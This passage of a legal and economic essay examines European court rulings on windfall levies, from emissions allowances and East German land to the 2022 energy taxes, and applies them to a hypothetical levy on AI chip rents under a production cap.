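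A government that auctioned permits to buy new chips would likewise collect the scarcity value of those chips and give start-ups an equal chance to bid. But a chip already in service, like the nuclear station, would earn a higher rent without needing a permit, so the auction would collect none of that gain from its owner.

### Spain's levy on income from electricity

Spain tried to recover the windfall while allowances were still free. In February 2006 the government decreed that it would reduce generators' pay by the value of their free allowances, and a ministerial order of November 2007 fixed the amounts for 2006. Efficient gas stations that emitted 0.365 tonnes per MWh set the Spanish wholesale price, so a station that needed no allowances owed

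levy = electricity produced × 0.365 × price of an allowance

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court in the case, explained the formula in her non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2013). In one of her examples, allowances cost €15.66 and a nuclear station would owe €5.72 per MWh. For a station with free allowances, officials multiplied the value of those allowances by 0.365 and divided the result by the station's own emissions per MWh. A coal station that emitted one tonne per MWh and had free allowances for all of it would therefore also owe €5.72 per MWh.

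Gas producers complained of discrimination. In one comparison, a gas station had received allowances worth €11.9 million and owed €7.4 million, or 62 percent of their value. A coal station had received €12.7 million and owed €3 million, or 24 percent. Kokott answered that Spain was taxing the rise in the price of electricity, which was the same for everyone. The coal station's extra allowances had covered its extra emissions and had not brought it a higher price.

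In October 2013 the Court upheld the levy. EU law barred any charge for receiving allowances, including one that a government imposed later, but did not guarantee that power companies could keep the profit from passing on the allowances' value. Spain's levy reduced income from electricity, including that of nuclear and hydroelectric stations that had no allowances. Companies could still sell spare allowances at the full market price, free of the levy, so they still had a reason to cut emissions. *Absorbing EU ETS windfall profits and the principle of free allowances* (2014), a note in the *Common Market Law Review*, described the ruling as the Court's first treatment of windfall profits that EU law itself had produced.

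Under the flawed formula, a coal station that cut its emissions from 1 tonne to 0.8 tonnes per MWh owed a higher levy, because officials divided by a smaller number. In Kokott's example, the cut saved allowances worth €7.1 million but added €2.4 million to the levy. She thought Spain should not be allowed to charge a station more for reducing emissions. The Court was more lenient, reasoning that the levy weakened the incentive to cut emissions without removing it.

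Kokott also thought Spain could set a levy in November 2007 on income from 2006, if it was right about the windfall. If companies had known the exact charge in advance, they might have added it to their prices, and they had known since March 2006 that Spain meant to take the gain. Her point about notice is persuasive for most of the year, but the order also covered income from 1 January, two months before the decree took effect. The Court did not discuss whether the levy could apply retroactively.

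The Court's reasoning is strongest for stations that already existed. A carbon price is meant partly to make nuclear and hydroelectric power more profitable so that companies build more of it, and a permanent levy on the Spanish model would cancel that reward for new stations too.

### The Czech and Slovak taxes on allowances

The Czech Republic taxed the allowances themselves, charging electricity producers a 32 percent gift tax on those they received free in 2011 and 2012. It valued the allowances at the market price on 28 February and spent the revenue on support for solar power. Carbon Pulse reports a price of about €11 for the period, so a company owed about €3.50 per allowance, whether or not it had raised its prices. The company ŠKO-Energo challenged a tax bill of 20.5 million koruna.

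In its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union classed the Czech tax on free allowances as a charge for receiving them. EU law let governments charge for up to 10 percent of allowances in the years the tax covered, and the Czech government argued that its tax came to less than 10 percent of their total value. The court ruled that the limit applied to the number of allowances, and to each industry separately, so a government could not apply the full national 10 percent to power companies alone. It left the final calculation to the Czech courts. In July 2015 the country's Supreme Administrative Court ruled against the tax, according to Carbon Pulse's *Czech court rules against tax on EU carbon permits*. The utility CEZ had joined the case to recover 5.3 billion koruna.

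Slovakia's tax did more damage to the trading system. It took 80 percent of the market value of free allowances that companies sold or left unused in 2011 and 2012, but did not tax those they used to cover emissions. Suppose a company could avoid a tonne of emissions for €6 and sell the spare allowance for €10. Without the tax it would make €4. With the tax it would keep only €2 of the sale price and lose €4, so it would go on polluting. Spain's levy, by contrast, applied to electricity but not to allowances that companies sold. In *PPC Power* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Slovak tax removed almost all incentive to invest in cutting emissions and was incompatible with EU law, though Slovakia had abolished it long before the ruling.

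The Court returned to the subject in April 2026, after the Hungarian fertilizer maker Nitrogénművek challenged a tax of €36 per tonne on large recipients of free allowances. EU law forbids such a tax if it cancels out the help that free allowances give to industries facing foreign competition, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A national law which neutralises the compensatory effect of CO2 emission allowances* (2026). The judges thought that the Hungarian tax probably did so but left the national court to decide. Bloomberg Tax's *European Court of Justice Issues Preliminary Ruling on Carbon Dioxide Taxation* (2026) notes that the tax also covered emissions from before it took effect.

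The distinction between income from electricity and the allowance itself matters because the allowance's resale value rewards a company for polluting less, and Spain left that value intact. These judgments interpret an emissions law, so they would not bar a levy on chips. They would become relevant if the EU capped chips and promised holders they could keep theirs free of charge, because a national tax on holding chips might then break that promise.

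Under a cap, chip prices also move the existing chips to whoever can use them best. Suppose a chip is worth $20,000 to its holder and $30,000 to a start-up. If the state took 80 percent of a $30,000 sale, the holder would receive only $6,000, so it would keep the chip instead of selling. A tax like Slovakia's would therefore harm the firms that the cap had already shut out.

### When should people pay for what the government gives them?

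The Takings Clause requires the US government to pay for property it takes, but no explicit counterpart requires owners to pay for value the government gives them. In *Givings* (2001), the legal scholars Bell and Parchomovsky argued that the law needs one. American courts say it is unfair to make a few people bear burdens that belong to the whole public, and they thought it equally unfair to give a few people benefits that belong to everyone. Bell and Parchomovsky also feared corruption, because a politician who enriches friends often leaves no obvious victim to sue.

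They distinguished three types of giving. The government may hand over property, such as a broadcasting right, or relax a rule, such as a limit on building. It may also raise the value of property it has not touched, as when it builds a park near houses. They called this third type a derivative giving. Free allowances are a case of handing over property. The nuclear station's gain is a derivative giving. The chip owner's gain is too, because a production cap restricts manufacturers and raises the value of existing chips, which it does not regulate.

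Recipients should not have to pay for every benefit. Bell and Parchomovsky asked whether the reverse act would count as a taking, whether the recipients form a recognizable group, whether the benefit is closely connected with a taking from someone else, and whether recipients can refuse it.

Chip holders are clearly a recognizable group, but anyone who wants to charge them would find it hard to show that the reverse act, lifting the cap, would be a taking. Chip prices would fall, but owners would keep their machines and could use them as before, so an American court would probably find no taking. Bell and Parchomovsky might disagree, because they took a broader view than the courts of losses that government projects cause to nearby property. If lifting the cap would not be a taking, a state could still tax the gain from imposing it, but would need another justification, such as the argument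 from unearned increment.

The connection with a taking bears on whether holders owe compensation to the firms left out. In Bell and Parchomovsky's example, a town forbids Belinda to add two floors to her house. The ban costs her $40,000 and preserves a sea view worth $40,000 to her neighbor Clarence. They suggest that perhaps Clarence, rather than the public, should compensate her. A start-up that can't buy chips resembles Belinda only loosely, because she lost a right attached to a house she owned, while the start-up lost a chance to buy something. A chip manufacturer is more like her, because the cap stops it from fully using its own factories. But it may also profit from higher prices on the chips it still sells, and those profits would reduce anything holders owed it.

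Whether recipients can refuse a benefit affects when they should pay for it. A landowner who gets permission to build higher can decline by not building, so the government can charge at once. A homeowner beside a new park can't decline the rise in the home's value, and Bell and Parchomovsky would usually wait to charge until the owner sold it. Buyers can easily refuse a permit for a new chip, and an auction is a simple way to charge for one. Owners can't easily refuse a rise in the value of chips they have already installed, but waiting for a sale would work badly because many will run their chips until they wear out. It would make more sense to collect the charge as the chip earns its higher rent, much as Spain did with electricity.

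### Allowances were gifts, but chips were purchases

Companies got their allowances free from the state, whereas chip owners paid manufacturers about $31,000 for each H100, and this difference matters to fairness. Kokott thought that giving some companies valuable advantages without a return or other justification violated equal treatment. Taking back the whole value of an allowance would have left its recipient no poorer than a company that had never received one, but taking the whole value of a chip would also take what its owner had paid for it.

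Many of those who gained from Europe's cap, however, had received no free allowances. Among them were the owners of Spain's nuclear and hydroelectric stations, who had invested in their plants. Spain still charged them for their gains from the rise in price, and the Court allowed it. They are the closest European parallel to chip owners. The parallel gives only limited support for a levy, because the Court decided whether Spain had complied with the emissions law, not whether it had treated the owners fairly.

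Spain could also measure the gain more easily because allowances traded at a public price, which let officials estimate how much of the electricity price came from the cap and how much from fuel or demand. Nobody could do this for chips if a government simply gave each factory a production limit, but tradable permits would help. If a new chip cost $30,000 to make and sell, including a normal profit, and buyers would pay $42,000 for it, a permit to buy one would sell for about $12,000. An older chip that did half as much work and had half as long to run would then have gained roughly $3,000. Manufacturers could distort this measure by raising prices, which would shift part of the scarcity rent to them and lower the price of permits.

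## East German land: a windfall taken back without payment

In *Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether a state may take back a gain that its own legislation has given to property owners. Heirs to East German farmland had complained that Germany took their land without paying. The judges who upheld Spain's levy on electricity did not have to decide that question. The European Court of Human Rights, which sits in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU, hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

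### How the heirs became full owners

In September 1945, the authorities in the Soviet-occupied zone of Germany seized every estate over 100 hectares. According to Deutsch's *Expropriation without Compensation* (2005), they wanted to reduce the power of large landowners and secure the food supply. They divided the land into plots averaging eight hectares and gave these to farmers who had little or no land. The farmers' certificates described the plots as private property that their heirs could inherit. But owners could not sell or divide their plots, could lease them only in exceptional cases, and had to deliver part of the harvest to the state.

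Under later decrees, an heir could keep a plot only by farming it as a member of a cooperative or as a laborer. Otherwise the plot went back to the state. Officials did not always enforce this rule, because cooperatives generally ran the land anyway. As a result, some heirs with other jobs remained owners on paper.

In March 1990, four months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, East Germany's parliament lifted all restrictions on selling or leasing the plots. The statute, known as the Modrow Law after the head of government, took effect two days before the country's first free elections. It was very short and did not mention heirs. It remained in force when Germany reunified that October, and heirs who had never farmed could then treat their plots like any other property.

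The German parliament reversed this in July 1992. Heirs of registered owners who had died before the Modrow Law took effect could now keep the land only if they had worked in farming, forestry or the food industry on 15 March 1990 or in the ten years before. Because that date had already passed, heirs could not qualify by taking up farming. The courts also required them to have belonged to an East German cooperative. The tax authorities could claim the land of heirs who failed these tests without compensating them.

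Suppose two factory workers each inherited a plot in 1976. One district council applied the rules and took the land back, while the other forgot to do so. In March 1990 the second worker became the full owner of eight hectares, and the first had nothing. The 1992 act put the second worker in the same position as the first.

Five heirs complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Heidi Jahn and her brother Albert Thurm had inherited their land in 1976 and lost it after trying to sell it in 1994. Two sisters had leased theirs to a farming company for twelve years. Edith Loth had left farming in 1980 to work as a cleaner at the Ministry of State Security, and the local town had built a leisure center on her land. The German courts took the land from her but let her keep what the town had paid her for using it before the 1992 act came into force.

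The two sides disagreed about how many people had lost land. For one state, Mecklenburg-West Pomerania, the government counted 4,400 claims against heirs and 41,000 cases in which heirs kept their plots. The applicants estimated that between 50,000 and 70,000 people had lost land across eastern Germany.

### What the property guarantee covers

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention gives every person and company a right to "the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions". A state may take possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, but it may still enforce laws to control the use of property or to collect taxes. Unlike the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, the article does not mention compensation, but the judges have interpreted it to include a duty to pay.

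According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), "possessions" covers more than physical goods and has a meaning independent of national law. It includes claims that a person has a "legitimate expectation" of collecting. A right that the state can revoke also counts until the state revokes it. An H100 chip would clearly qualify, as would rent its owner had already earned. It is more doubtful that next year's rent at a scarcity price would count as a separate possession, at least until a tenant has signed a lease.

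When a state interferes with possessions, the judges ask whether it had a proper legal basis, whether it acted in the public interest, and whether it struck a fair balance between the public and the owner. States rarely fail on public interest, because the judges accept a legislature's view unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The fair balance requirement is harder to meet. A state that takes property should normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, though not always the full market price. The judges allow a state to pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances.

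This test can allow laws that give some people undeserved gains. In *James*, the European Court of Human Rights (1986) upheld a British reform that let long-term tenants buy out their landlords, although some tenants made windfall profits. Parliament had considered it unjust for the landlords to gain by recovering the property when the leases ended. But unlike the German heirs, who received nothing, the landlords received some compensation.

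### Why the judges disagreed

In *Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2004), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found against Germany. They saw no need to examine the heirs' earlier rights under East German law, because the Modrow Law had made them full owners regardless. They held that Germany could correct that law two years later, but only if it compensated the heirs. They also noted that East Germany's land reform had itself dispossessed earlier owners, which might affect how much compensation the heirs should get.

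Germany asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, which reversed the ruling by eleven votes to six. The majority gave much more weight to the land's history. The heirs would have lost their plots before 1990 if East German officials had applied their own rules. An unelected parliament had passed the Modrow Law as the regime collapsed, and because the law did not mention heirs, the position of those who did not farm was uncertain. Germany had acted within a reasonable time, less than two years after reunification, while dealing with many other property disputes.

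The majority also accepted that ownership should not depend on whether a particular official had done his job. In its view, the heirs had "undeniably" received a windfall, so taking the land back without payment was not disproportionate. It noted that some of the land went to farmers rather than to the state.

Four of the dissenters, led by Judges Costa and Borrego Borrego, replied that the Modrow Law came out of negotiations between the two German states and that the united country had made it part of its own law. They noted that the Court had awarded substantial compensation to the former king of Greece after he lost his throne, yet gave these more modest applicants nothing. Judge Pavlovschi observed that the authorities of reunified Germany had registered the heirs as owners. He did not think a state could change its law to its own advantage and call the change an exceptional circumstance.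 Judge Ress thought it entirely normal for a parliament to correct its own mistakes. He also distinguished *James*, where the state had settled a dispute between private parties, from a case where the state took the land for itself.

Judge Cabral Barreto took a middle position. He agreed that the heirs had come to own the land largely through chance and oversight, but still found a violation because they had received no compensation. Even so, he would have awarded them only their legal costs.

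The dissenters were right that parliaments often correct mistakes, and a court that excused every correction would leave owners with little protection. But the majority was more persuasive on fairness, because if an heir who lost a plot in 1980 had no claim to payment, it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay another heir whose only advantage was that an official forgot to apply the same rule. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept reunification as an excuse for every uncompensated loss, and in *Althoff and Others v. Germany* (2011) it ruled against Germany in another dispute over East German property.

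*Jahn* gives a government only limited support for a levy on chips. The heirs had paid nothing for their plots and would have had nothing if officials had followed the rules, so the whole plot was a windfall. Holders bought their chips, so the same reasoning applies only to what the cap adds to the price. A government that passed a cap after years of public debate could hardly call the gain to holders a hidden loophole. It also could not expect a court to be as patient about a two-year delay, since it would not be merging two legal systems.

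Uncertainty about the law also weakened the heirs' case, and governments could abuse that argument. Chip buyers have known since 2025 that new restrictions are possible. If that knowledge were enough to defeat their claims, a state could gain the power to take property by keeping its policy unsettled.

### How much further a state may go with a tax

A levy that let owners keep their chips would probably count as a tax, and the Court gives states wide discretion over taxes. It has allowed a retroactive tax law to stop companies from keeping a windfall.

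British building societies, which take savings and lend money for homes, used to pay tax on savers' interest once a year, based on their accounts. The Independent's *Building societies win tax decision* describes the switch to quarterly payments in 1986. For a society whose accounting year ended in September, the last annual bill covered interest up to September 1985, while the quarterly payments covered interest from April 1986. Without a special rule, the six months of interest in between would have escaped tax.

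The government issued regulations to cover the gap, but in 1990 one society, the Woolwich, won a court ruling that they were invalid. Parliament then validated them retroactively for every society except the Woolwich, which ended the others' claims for refunds. Three of those societies, including the National and Provincial and the Leeds Permanent, challenged the United Kingdom in Strasbourg and lost in 1997, in a case usually called *National & Provincial*.

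In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights later explained that there was an "obvious and compelling public interest" in stopping companies from profiting from a change in how they paid tax. It added that retroactive taxes mainly served to repair technical defects in the law. Parliament had always meant to tax the societies' interest, and the societies had found a flaw in the regulations. A government that imposed a chip cap without mentioning a levy could not claim that a later levy only carried out its original plan.

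*N.K.M.* itself shows where discretion over taxes ends. The applicant had worked for the Hungarian state for thirty years when a ministry dismissed her in 2011. The law entitled her to eight months' salary as severance. A new tax took 98 percent of everything above 3.5 million forints, about €12,000. Her severance exceeded that limit by 2.4 million forints, and she paid about 52 percent of the total in tax, compared with an ordinary income tax rate of 16 percent. The final version of the tax had taken effect about ten weeks before her job ended.

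The seven judges unanimously found a violation. They accepted that Hungary had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and did not treat the tax rate as decisive in itself. They objected to the burden on this particular applicant, who had acted in good faith, had no time to prepare, and lost the money just when she became unemployed. The tax singled out a group of dismissed public employees, and no official had considered her circumstances. The judges expressly contrasted her position with the building societies' windfall, and awarded her €11,000. Six weeks later, the European Court of Human Rights also found a violation in *Gáll v. Hungary* (2013).

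How widely *N.K.M.* applies is disputed. Leijten (2013), a legal researcher at Leiden University, thought several of its arguments invited misuse by later applicants. Three of the seven judges wrote separately that they did not read the judgment as creating new principles on retroactive taxes. They said they had voted as they did largely because of the peculiar way Hungary had introduced and applied the tax. Hungary had reenacted the tax after its constitutional court struck it down, and had restricted that court's power to review tax laws.

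A chip levy would resemble the British case in taxing a windfall and the Hungarian case in singling out a small group. Whether it is lawful could therefore depend on how well officials measure the windfall. In the earlier example, where a cap raises the hourly rent of an H100 from $2.35 to $2.75, a 90 percent levy on the 40-cent windfall takes 36 cents. If officials wrongly use the old price of $1.70 as the baseline, the levy takes 94.5 cents, more than twice the windfall. Holders could then reasonably complain of an excessive burden, especially if the law gave them no way to challenge the figure.

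The wording of the cap would matter too. A promise that owners could keep and use their chips would not cover rents. But if the law also said that holders would face no special charges, they could invoke the principle in *N.K.M.* that people acting in good faith "should not be frustrated in their statute-based expectations without specific and compelling reasons".

### The case for protecting plans

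The judges in *N.K.M.* gave a moral as well as a legal reason for their ruling. Good government depends on trust, and civil servants will not plan their lives around a promise the state can easily withdraw. The reliance argument extends this idea to anyone who commits money or years of work under the existing rules.

The political theorist Alexander Brown argues in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* (2017) that if a public authority is responsible for leading people to expect something, it may owe them a remedy when it disappoints them. On this view, a government that had urged companies to build data centers would owe them more consideration than one that had merely allowed it. But no government would normally have led chip buyers to expect a cap that multiplied their rents.

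In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (2011), Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha argue that people in rich countries can, with qualifications, legitimately expect to go on emitting greenhouse gases at high levels, even though those emissions exceed a fair share. This expectation does not give them a right to continue forever, but it limits how societies may respond to climate change, because people have built their lives around what they could reasonably expect. Like Schuessler's argument for grandfathering, this could help chip owners contest a sudden order to switch off their machines, but not a levy that left their original plans intact.

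### The case for leaving the risk with investors

Critics reply that nobody should expect the law to stay the same. In *Legal Transitions* (1977), the American tax scholar Michael Graetz challenged the idea that investors deserve protection whenever Congress removes a tax advantage. He thought they should allow for such changes, as they do for changes in the market. The reliance argument may also be circular, because investors can count on compensation only if the state usually pays it.

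Graetz also questioned the sharp distinction between retroactive and future taxes. A tax on future income alone still lowers an asset's price immediately, as Mill had noted of land, so the current owner bears a loss. Graetz preferred to delay or phase in such a tax rather than exempt existing owners forever.

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), compared compensation for legal change to free insurance from the state. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and will return $130 million if the law lets it operate, but nothing if a safety rule closes it. If the chance of closure is 50%, the average return is $65 million, and investors should not build. If the state promises to refund the cost after a closure, the average return rises to $115 million, which encourages investors to build a data center that society may later regret.

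But Kaplow applied the same reasoning to gains, so his is also an argument against windfall taxes. If investors keep the profits from a reform, they have reason to prepare for it. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, defends windfalls in radio spectrum similarly, arguing that the prospect of a large payment encourages license holders to free up spectrum that others could use better.

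Whether this defense works for chips depends on what owners would do to prepare. Stockpiling chips would weaken the cap, but writing software that needs fewer chips would help society adjust. A levy on hardware rents would leave most of the reward for writing that software untouched. Unlike spectrum holders who agree to give up their licenses, a company that keeps running its H100s does nothing to earn the higher price.

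The comparison with market risk also has a weakness, because a legislature can single out an unpopular company in a way that a fall in demand does not. Investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many industries, but a civil servant depends on one government for her career. Large AI companies and their shareholders are better placed than she was to bear a change in the law, though a small firm with one cluster of chips may not be.

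### Keeping a chip, recovering its cost and profiting from a cap

Graetz and Kaplow give good reasons not to guarantee investors against every change in the law, but some reliance claims survive their criticism. A chip owner's strongest claim is to go on using the machine for lawful work. People buy equipment to use it, and an order to switch it off defeats that purpose. A serious danger might justify the order, but the owner would still have a good case for compensation or time to adjust.

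The owner also has a claim that the state should not stop them from recovering the chip's cost, but this protects a fair chance in the market, not a particular result. In the earlier case, a cap holds the price at $2.75 an hour when new chips would have pushed it down to $1.80. Suppose a cloud company needs $2.00 to repay its investment with an ordinary return. A levy of 95 cents leaves it 20 cents short. The rules before the cap would have left it just as short, because they allowed other firms to buy chips and compete. Reliance on those rules gives the company no claim to the missing 20 cents, let alone to the whole 95.

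The company did not rely on a scarcity gain when it bought its chips, borrowed money and hired staff, because it was not counting on the cap. Taking the gain would therefore not disrupt those decisions.

People can make plans based on a gain they did not expect. The German heirs had not planned for the Modrow Law when they inherited, but two of them signed a twelve-year lease before the 1992 act. A chip owner might likewise use two years of scarcity rent to build a data center or pay higher wages. If the state then demanded all of that money back, it could ruin a company that had reasonably treated the income as its own.

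Under the German courts' rulings, Edith Loth lost the land but kept what she had received from the town before the correcting act took effect. A government that was late in taxing chip owners could likewise leave past rents alone and tax only later ones. Holders would then have little ground to complain about money they had already spent, though those who had signed long contracts might need a transitional period. Announcing the levy on the same day as the cap would prevent most plans that rely on keeping the rents.

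## The 2022 energy crisis: European levies on surplus revenue

In 2022 the European Union began taking windfalls from energy companies while the scarcity that caused them continued. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February had cut the natural gas available in Europe by more than half. Gas-fired stations often set the price of all electricity, so owners of wind farms and nuclear plants earned far more without paying more for fuel. On 6 October the Council of the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1854, which created one levy on electricity revenue and another on fossil-fuel profits.

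### Two ways to measure a surplus

The first levy capped the revenue that certain electricity producers could keep at €180 per megawatt-hour. It covered wind, solar, nuclear, lignite and several other sources whose running costs were usually below the market price. Vovk (2026), in *The Uncertainty Regarding the Price Cap Levy of Regulation 2022/1854*, gives the example of a wind farm that sold electricity at €300, kept €180 and paid the other €120 to the government. Member states could choose to take only 90 percent of the surplus, in which case the farm paid €108 and kept €192. The cap applied from 1 December 2022 to 30 June 2023.

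The Council set the €180 cap well above the peak prices that investors could have expected before the war. The baseline was therefore an estimate of investors' expectations plus a margin, rather than the price on the day before the invasion.

The second levy, called the solidarity contribution, applied to companies in oil, gas, coal and refining. They owed at least

contribution = 33% × (taxable profit − 1.2 × average profit in 2018–2021)

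A company whose profits had averaged €100 million a year and then rose to €200 million had a surplus of €80 million and owed €26.4 million. Governments could apply the contribution to profits from 2022, 2023 or both.

The four-year average treated some companies harshly because it included the pandemic year of 2020. Suppose a second company had made €120 million in each of three years and lost €80 million in 2020. Its average was €70 million, so on the same €200 million profit it owed about €38 million. That was almost €12 million more than the first company owed, and the difference was due to the 2020 loss. Investors who complain that windfall taxes ignore their losses could fairly object that this tax charged companies more for having had them.

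### Revenue, investment and uneven national rules

The Council designed the solidarity contribution to raise €25 billion, according to Lunan's *ExxonMobil files suit against EU over windfall tax*. The Irish Examiner's *Corrib gas field operator's court challenge to windfall energy tax* reports that Vermilion, which operates a gas field off western Ireland, paid €98.9 million in windfall tax for 2022 and owed at least another €40 million for 2023.

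The electricity cap raised little money in Germany, Europe's largest economy. The government told the constitutional court that the cap had moved about €750 million from producers to consumers, while lawmakers had estimated the producers' administrative costs at €50 million. One reason for the low yield was that the cap began only in December 2022, after average wholesale prices had peaked in August at ten times their 2021 level. A levy on chip rents could also miss the most profitable months if a government started drafting it only after prices had risen.

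National rules differed widely. Italy had imposed a stricter cap before the EU acted. According to danovky.cz's *CJEU*, Romania took 80 percent of revenue above a threshold from November 2021 to March 2022 but exempted fossil-fuel and biomass producers, and the Court of Justice accepted that levy. Austria's law, quoted in the Austrian Constitutional Court's *Erkenntnis G 85 2024 vom 11.12.2024* (2024), covered revenue to the end of 2023 and for a further period, long after the EU cap had expired.

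Vovk links the uncertainty over the cap, and the many lawsuits, to the freedom governments had in applying it. The Court of Justice has so far allowed them much of that freedom. In December 2025, in a case brought by the power company Electrabel and others, it held that Belgium could estimate producers' revenue from presumptions instead of actual sales, provided the estimates were reasonable and reflected the real market. In January 2026 it accepted that Italy could use long-term average prices to set its cap below €180, as long as producers could cover their costs and still had reason to invest.

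The evidence on investment is thin and comes partly from interested parties. When the oil company ExxonMobil sued to annul the solidarity contribution, its spokesman said that future multibillion-euro projects would depend on how attractive Europe was (The Irish Times, *Exxon sues EU in move to block new windfall tax*, 2022). Experts told the German court that the sudden price peaks would not have led anyone to build new power stations, because construction takes years and nobody expected the prices to last. Their reasoning is convincing about that winter's profits, but it doesn't address whether investors would later demand higher returns because they expected another levy in the next crisis.

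### Why the German court upheld the electricity levy

Twenty-two operators of solar, wind and biomass plants challenged the German version of the cap and lost in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 28 November 2024* (1 BvR 460/23 and 1 BvR 611/23).

Germany replaced the single ceiling of €180 per megawatt-hour with a separate ceiling for each type of plant. For renewable energy, the ceiling was based on the price that state support guaranteed for twenty years, plus a safety margin. Stations burning petroleum products had a ceiling of €280 because they cost more to run. Operators owed 90 percent of revenue above their ceiling. If a wind farm's ceiling was €100 and it sold electricity at €300, it paid €180 and kept €120.

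The operators argued that this was a disguised tax to pay for affordable electricity, a public task. The court disagreed because the money never became state revenue. Operators paid the grid companies, which passed the money on to electricity suppliers so they could lower customers' bills. The government lent money to bridge the delay, and the grid companies repaid it. Parliament therefore needed only its power to regulate the energy industry, not its power to tax.

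The levy still interfered with the freedom to run a business, which in German law includes earning revenue at freely formed prices. The court considered the interference serious, partly because the operators had neither caused the gas shortage nor set the price of electricity. Mill, by contrast, thought that landlords had a weaker claim to an increase they had not caused. The two views are compatible, because an owner who did nothing to raise prices does not deserve a penalty but has not earned the increase either.

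The court found the levy justified because people can't do without electricity and many could not escape the higher bills. Operators were earning far more than investors had expected, and those profits gave no useful signal to build. The court also counted in the levy's favor that it was temporary and left most of the gains from the summer of 2022 untouched.

The judges warned that a shortage which produces exceptional profits in a competitive market does not by itself justify giving those profits to customers. They added that parliament may not make private companies pay for public aims with which they have no specific connection. The court also counted paperwork as a separate burden, since operators had to report details such as how much electricity they fed into the grid in each fifteen-minute period. The Federal Constitutional Court (2025) treated these questions as settled when it considered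 another complaint in May 2025.

A German scheme could use this model to move money from chip holders to firms that have to rent computing, without sending it through the treasury. The investment condition would be easier to meet than it was for electricity, because high prices cannot increase the supply of chips under a production cap. The other conditions would be harder to meet. A start-up's need for H100s is not like a household's need for heating and light, and a rise in rent from $1.70 to $2.75 an hour is small compared with a tenfold rise in electricity prices. Also, if the number of chips is fixed and every renter receives a discount for each hour used, renters will bid up the price, and much of the money will go back to the holders.

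An ordinary tax would avoid the court's limits on moving money between private companies, but it would have to be a type of tax that the German constitution recognizes. In 2017 the same court struck down a federal tax on nuclear fuel because it did not fit any of the listed types. A charge on each installed chip could fail for the same reason, since companies use chips, like nuclear fuel, in production, so a surcharge on corporate income would be safer.

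### Finished periods and continuing situations

German constitutional law distinguishes between two kinds of retroactive law. Genuine retroactivity changes the legal consequences of completed events, and the constitution normally forbids it. Courts make exceptions when, for example, people had reason to expect the change, the old law was unclear, or an overriding public interest requires it. Quasi-retroactivity changes the future treatment of something that began earlier and is still going on. Parliament may normally do this if the public interest outweighs people's trust in the old rules.

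Whether a German tax law is genuinely retroactive or only quasi-retroactive can depend on when it is passed. Liability for income tax arises at the end of the year, so a law passed in October that raises the tax on that whole year's income is only quasi-retroactive, even though it affects money earned in January. If parliament passes the same law the following January, it is genuinely retroactive because the liability has already arisen.

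Since 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court has given owners more protection within the second category. Private sellers of land used to owe tax on their gains only if they sold within two years of buying, and a 1999 law extended that period to ten years. Some owners had already held their land for more than two years and could have sold it tax-free before the change. The court held that the state could not tax the gains these owners had built up before the law was published. If such an owner had bought a plot for €100,000, and it was worth €150,000 when the law was published and later sold for €170,000, only €20,000 was taxable, as it would have been under Mill's valuation day.

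Germany's electricity act dated from 20 December 2022 but applied to revenue from 1 December. In October, the EU regulation had already set that starting date, so operators had little reason to be surprised.

EU law has no equally firm division. In October 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice on the solidarity contribution. He relied on the principle that a retroactive rule is acceptable only if a public interest requires it and the authorities respect legitimate expectations, according to *Podatek od nadzwyczajnych zysków firm paliwowych dopuszczalny tylko tymczasowo* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. He did not consider the EU regulation retroactive, because the Council had introduced it during the 2022 tax year.

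Ireland, however, did not pass its law until 2023, after that year had ended. Rantos accepted national laws of this kind because they applied only to exceptional revenue. Taken alone, this argument would defeat almost any claim of legitimate expectations in a dispute over a windfall, because windfalls are exceptional by definition. Notice is a better justification, since companies knew from October 2022 that a contribution was coming, what its minimum rate would be and how officials would calculate it. Holders of chips would have no such warning if a government announced a cap one year and, the next year, a levy on the first year's rents.

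### What Italy's court removed from the base

Italy introduced its own levy in early 2022, months before the EU regulation. It taxed energy companies on the increase in their sales minus purchases, as recorded for value added tax. The Italian Constitutional Court accepted the levy in principle and allowed increased turnover as a measure of ability to pay, but struck down the rule that counted excise duties as part of that turnover, according to *Excise duties must not be included in the taxable base* (2024), the court's summary of judgment 111/2024.

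Suppose a company buys fuel for €0.70 a liter and sells it for €1.50, which includes a margin of €0.10 and €0.70 in excise duty that it collects for the state. The formula counted the duty as income from sales but did not subtract the payment to the state as a purchase. If the company sold 100 million more liters than a year earlier, its taxable balance rose by €80 million, although it had earned only €10 million more. A levy of 25 percent on that balance would take €20 million, twice the company's additional earnings.

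The ruling removed excise duties from the levy and left the rest in force. According to the Italian Constitutional Court, a company whose case was already before a tax court in Cagliari then relied on the ruling to seek a refund of the part of the levy that came from those duties.

Officials could make a similar mistake with chips by taxing the increase in a cloud company's turnover. If electricity prices rose and the company passed the increase on to customers, its turnover would rise by the same amount, and it would owe tax on money it had paid to its power supplier. Hourly rent less running costs would be a better measure of the windfall.

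### Can a majority impose a levy on every member state?

The EU treaty normally requires every member state to agree before the Council harmonizes taxes. The Council instead adopted the 2022 regulation by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It relied on Article 122(1), which allows measures suited to the economic situation, especially when there are severe difficulties in supplying products such as energy.

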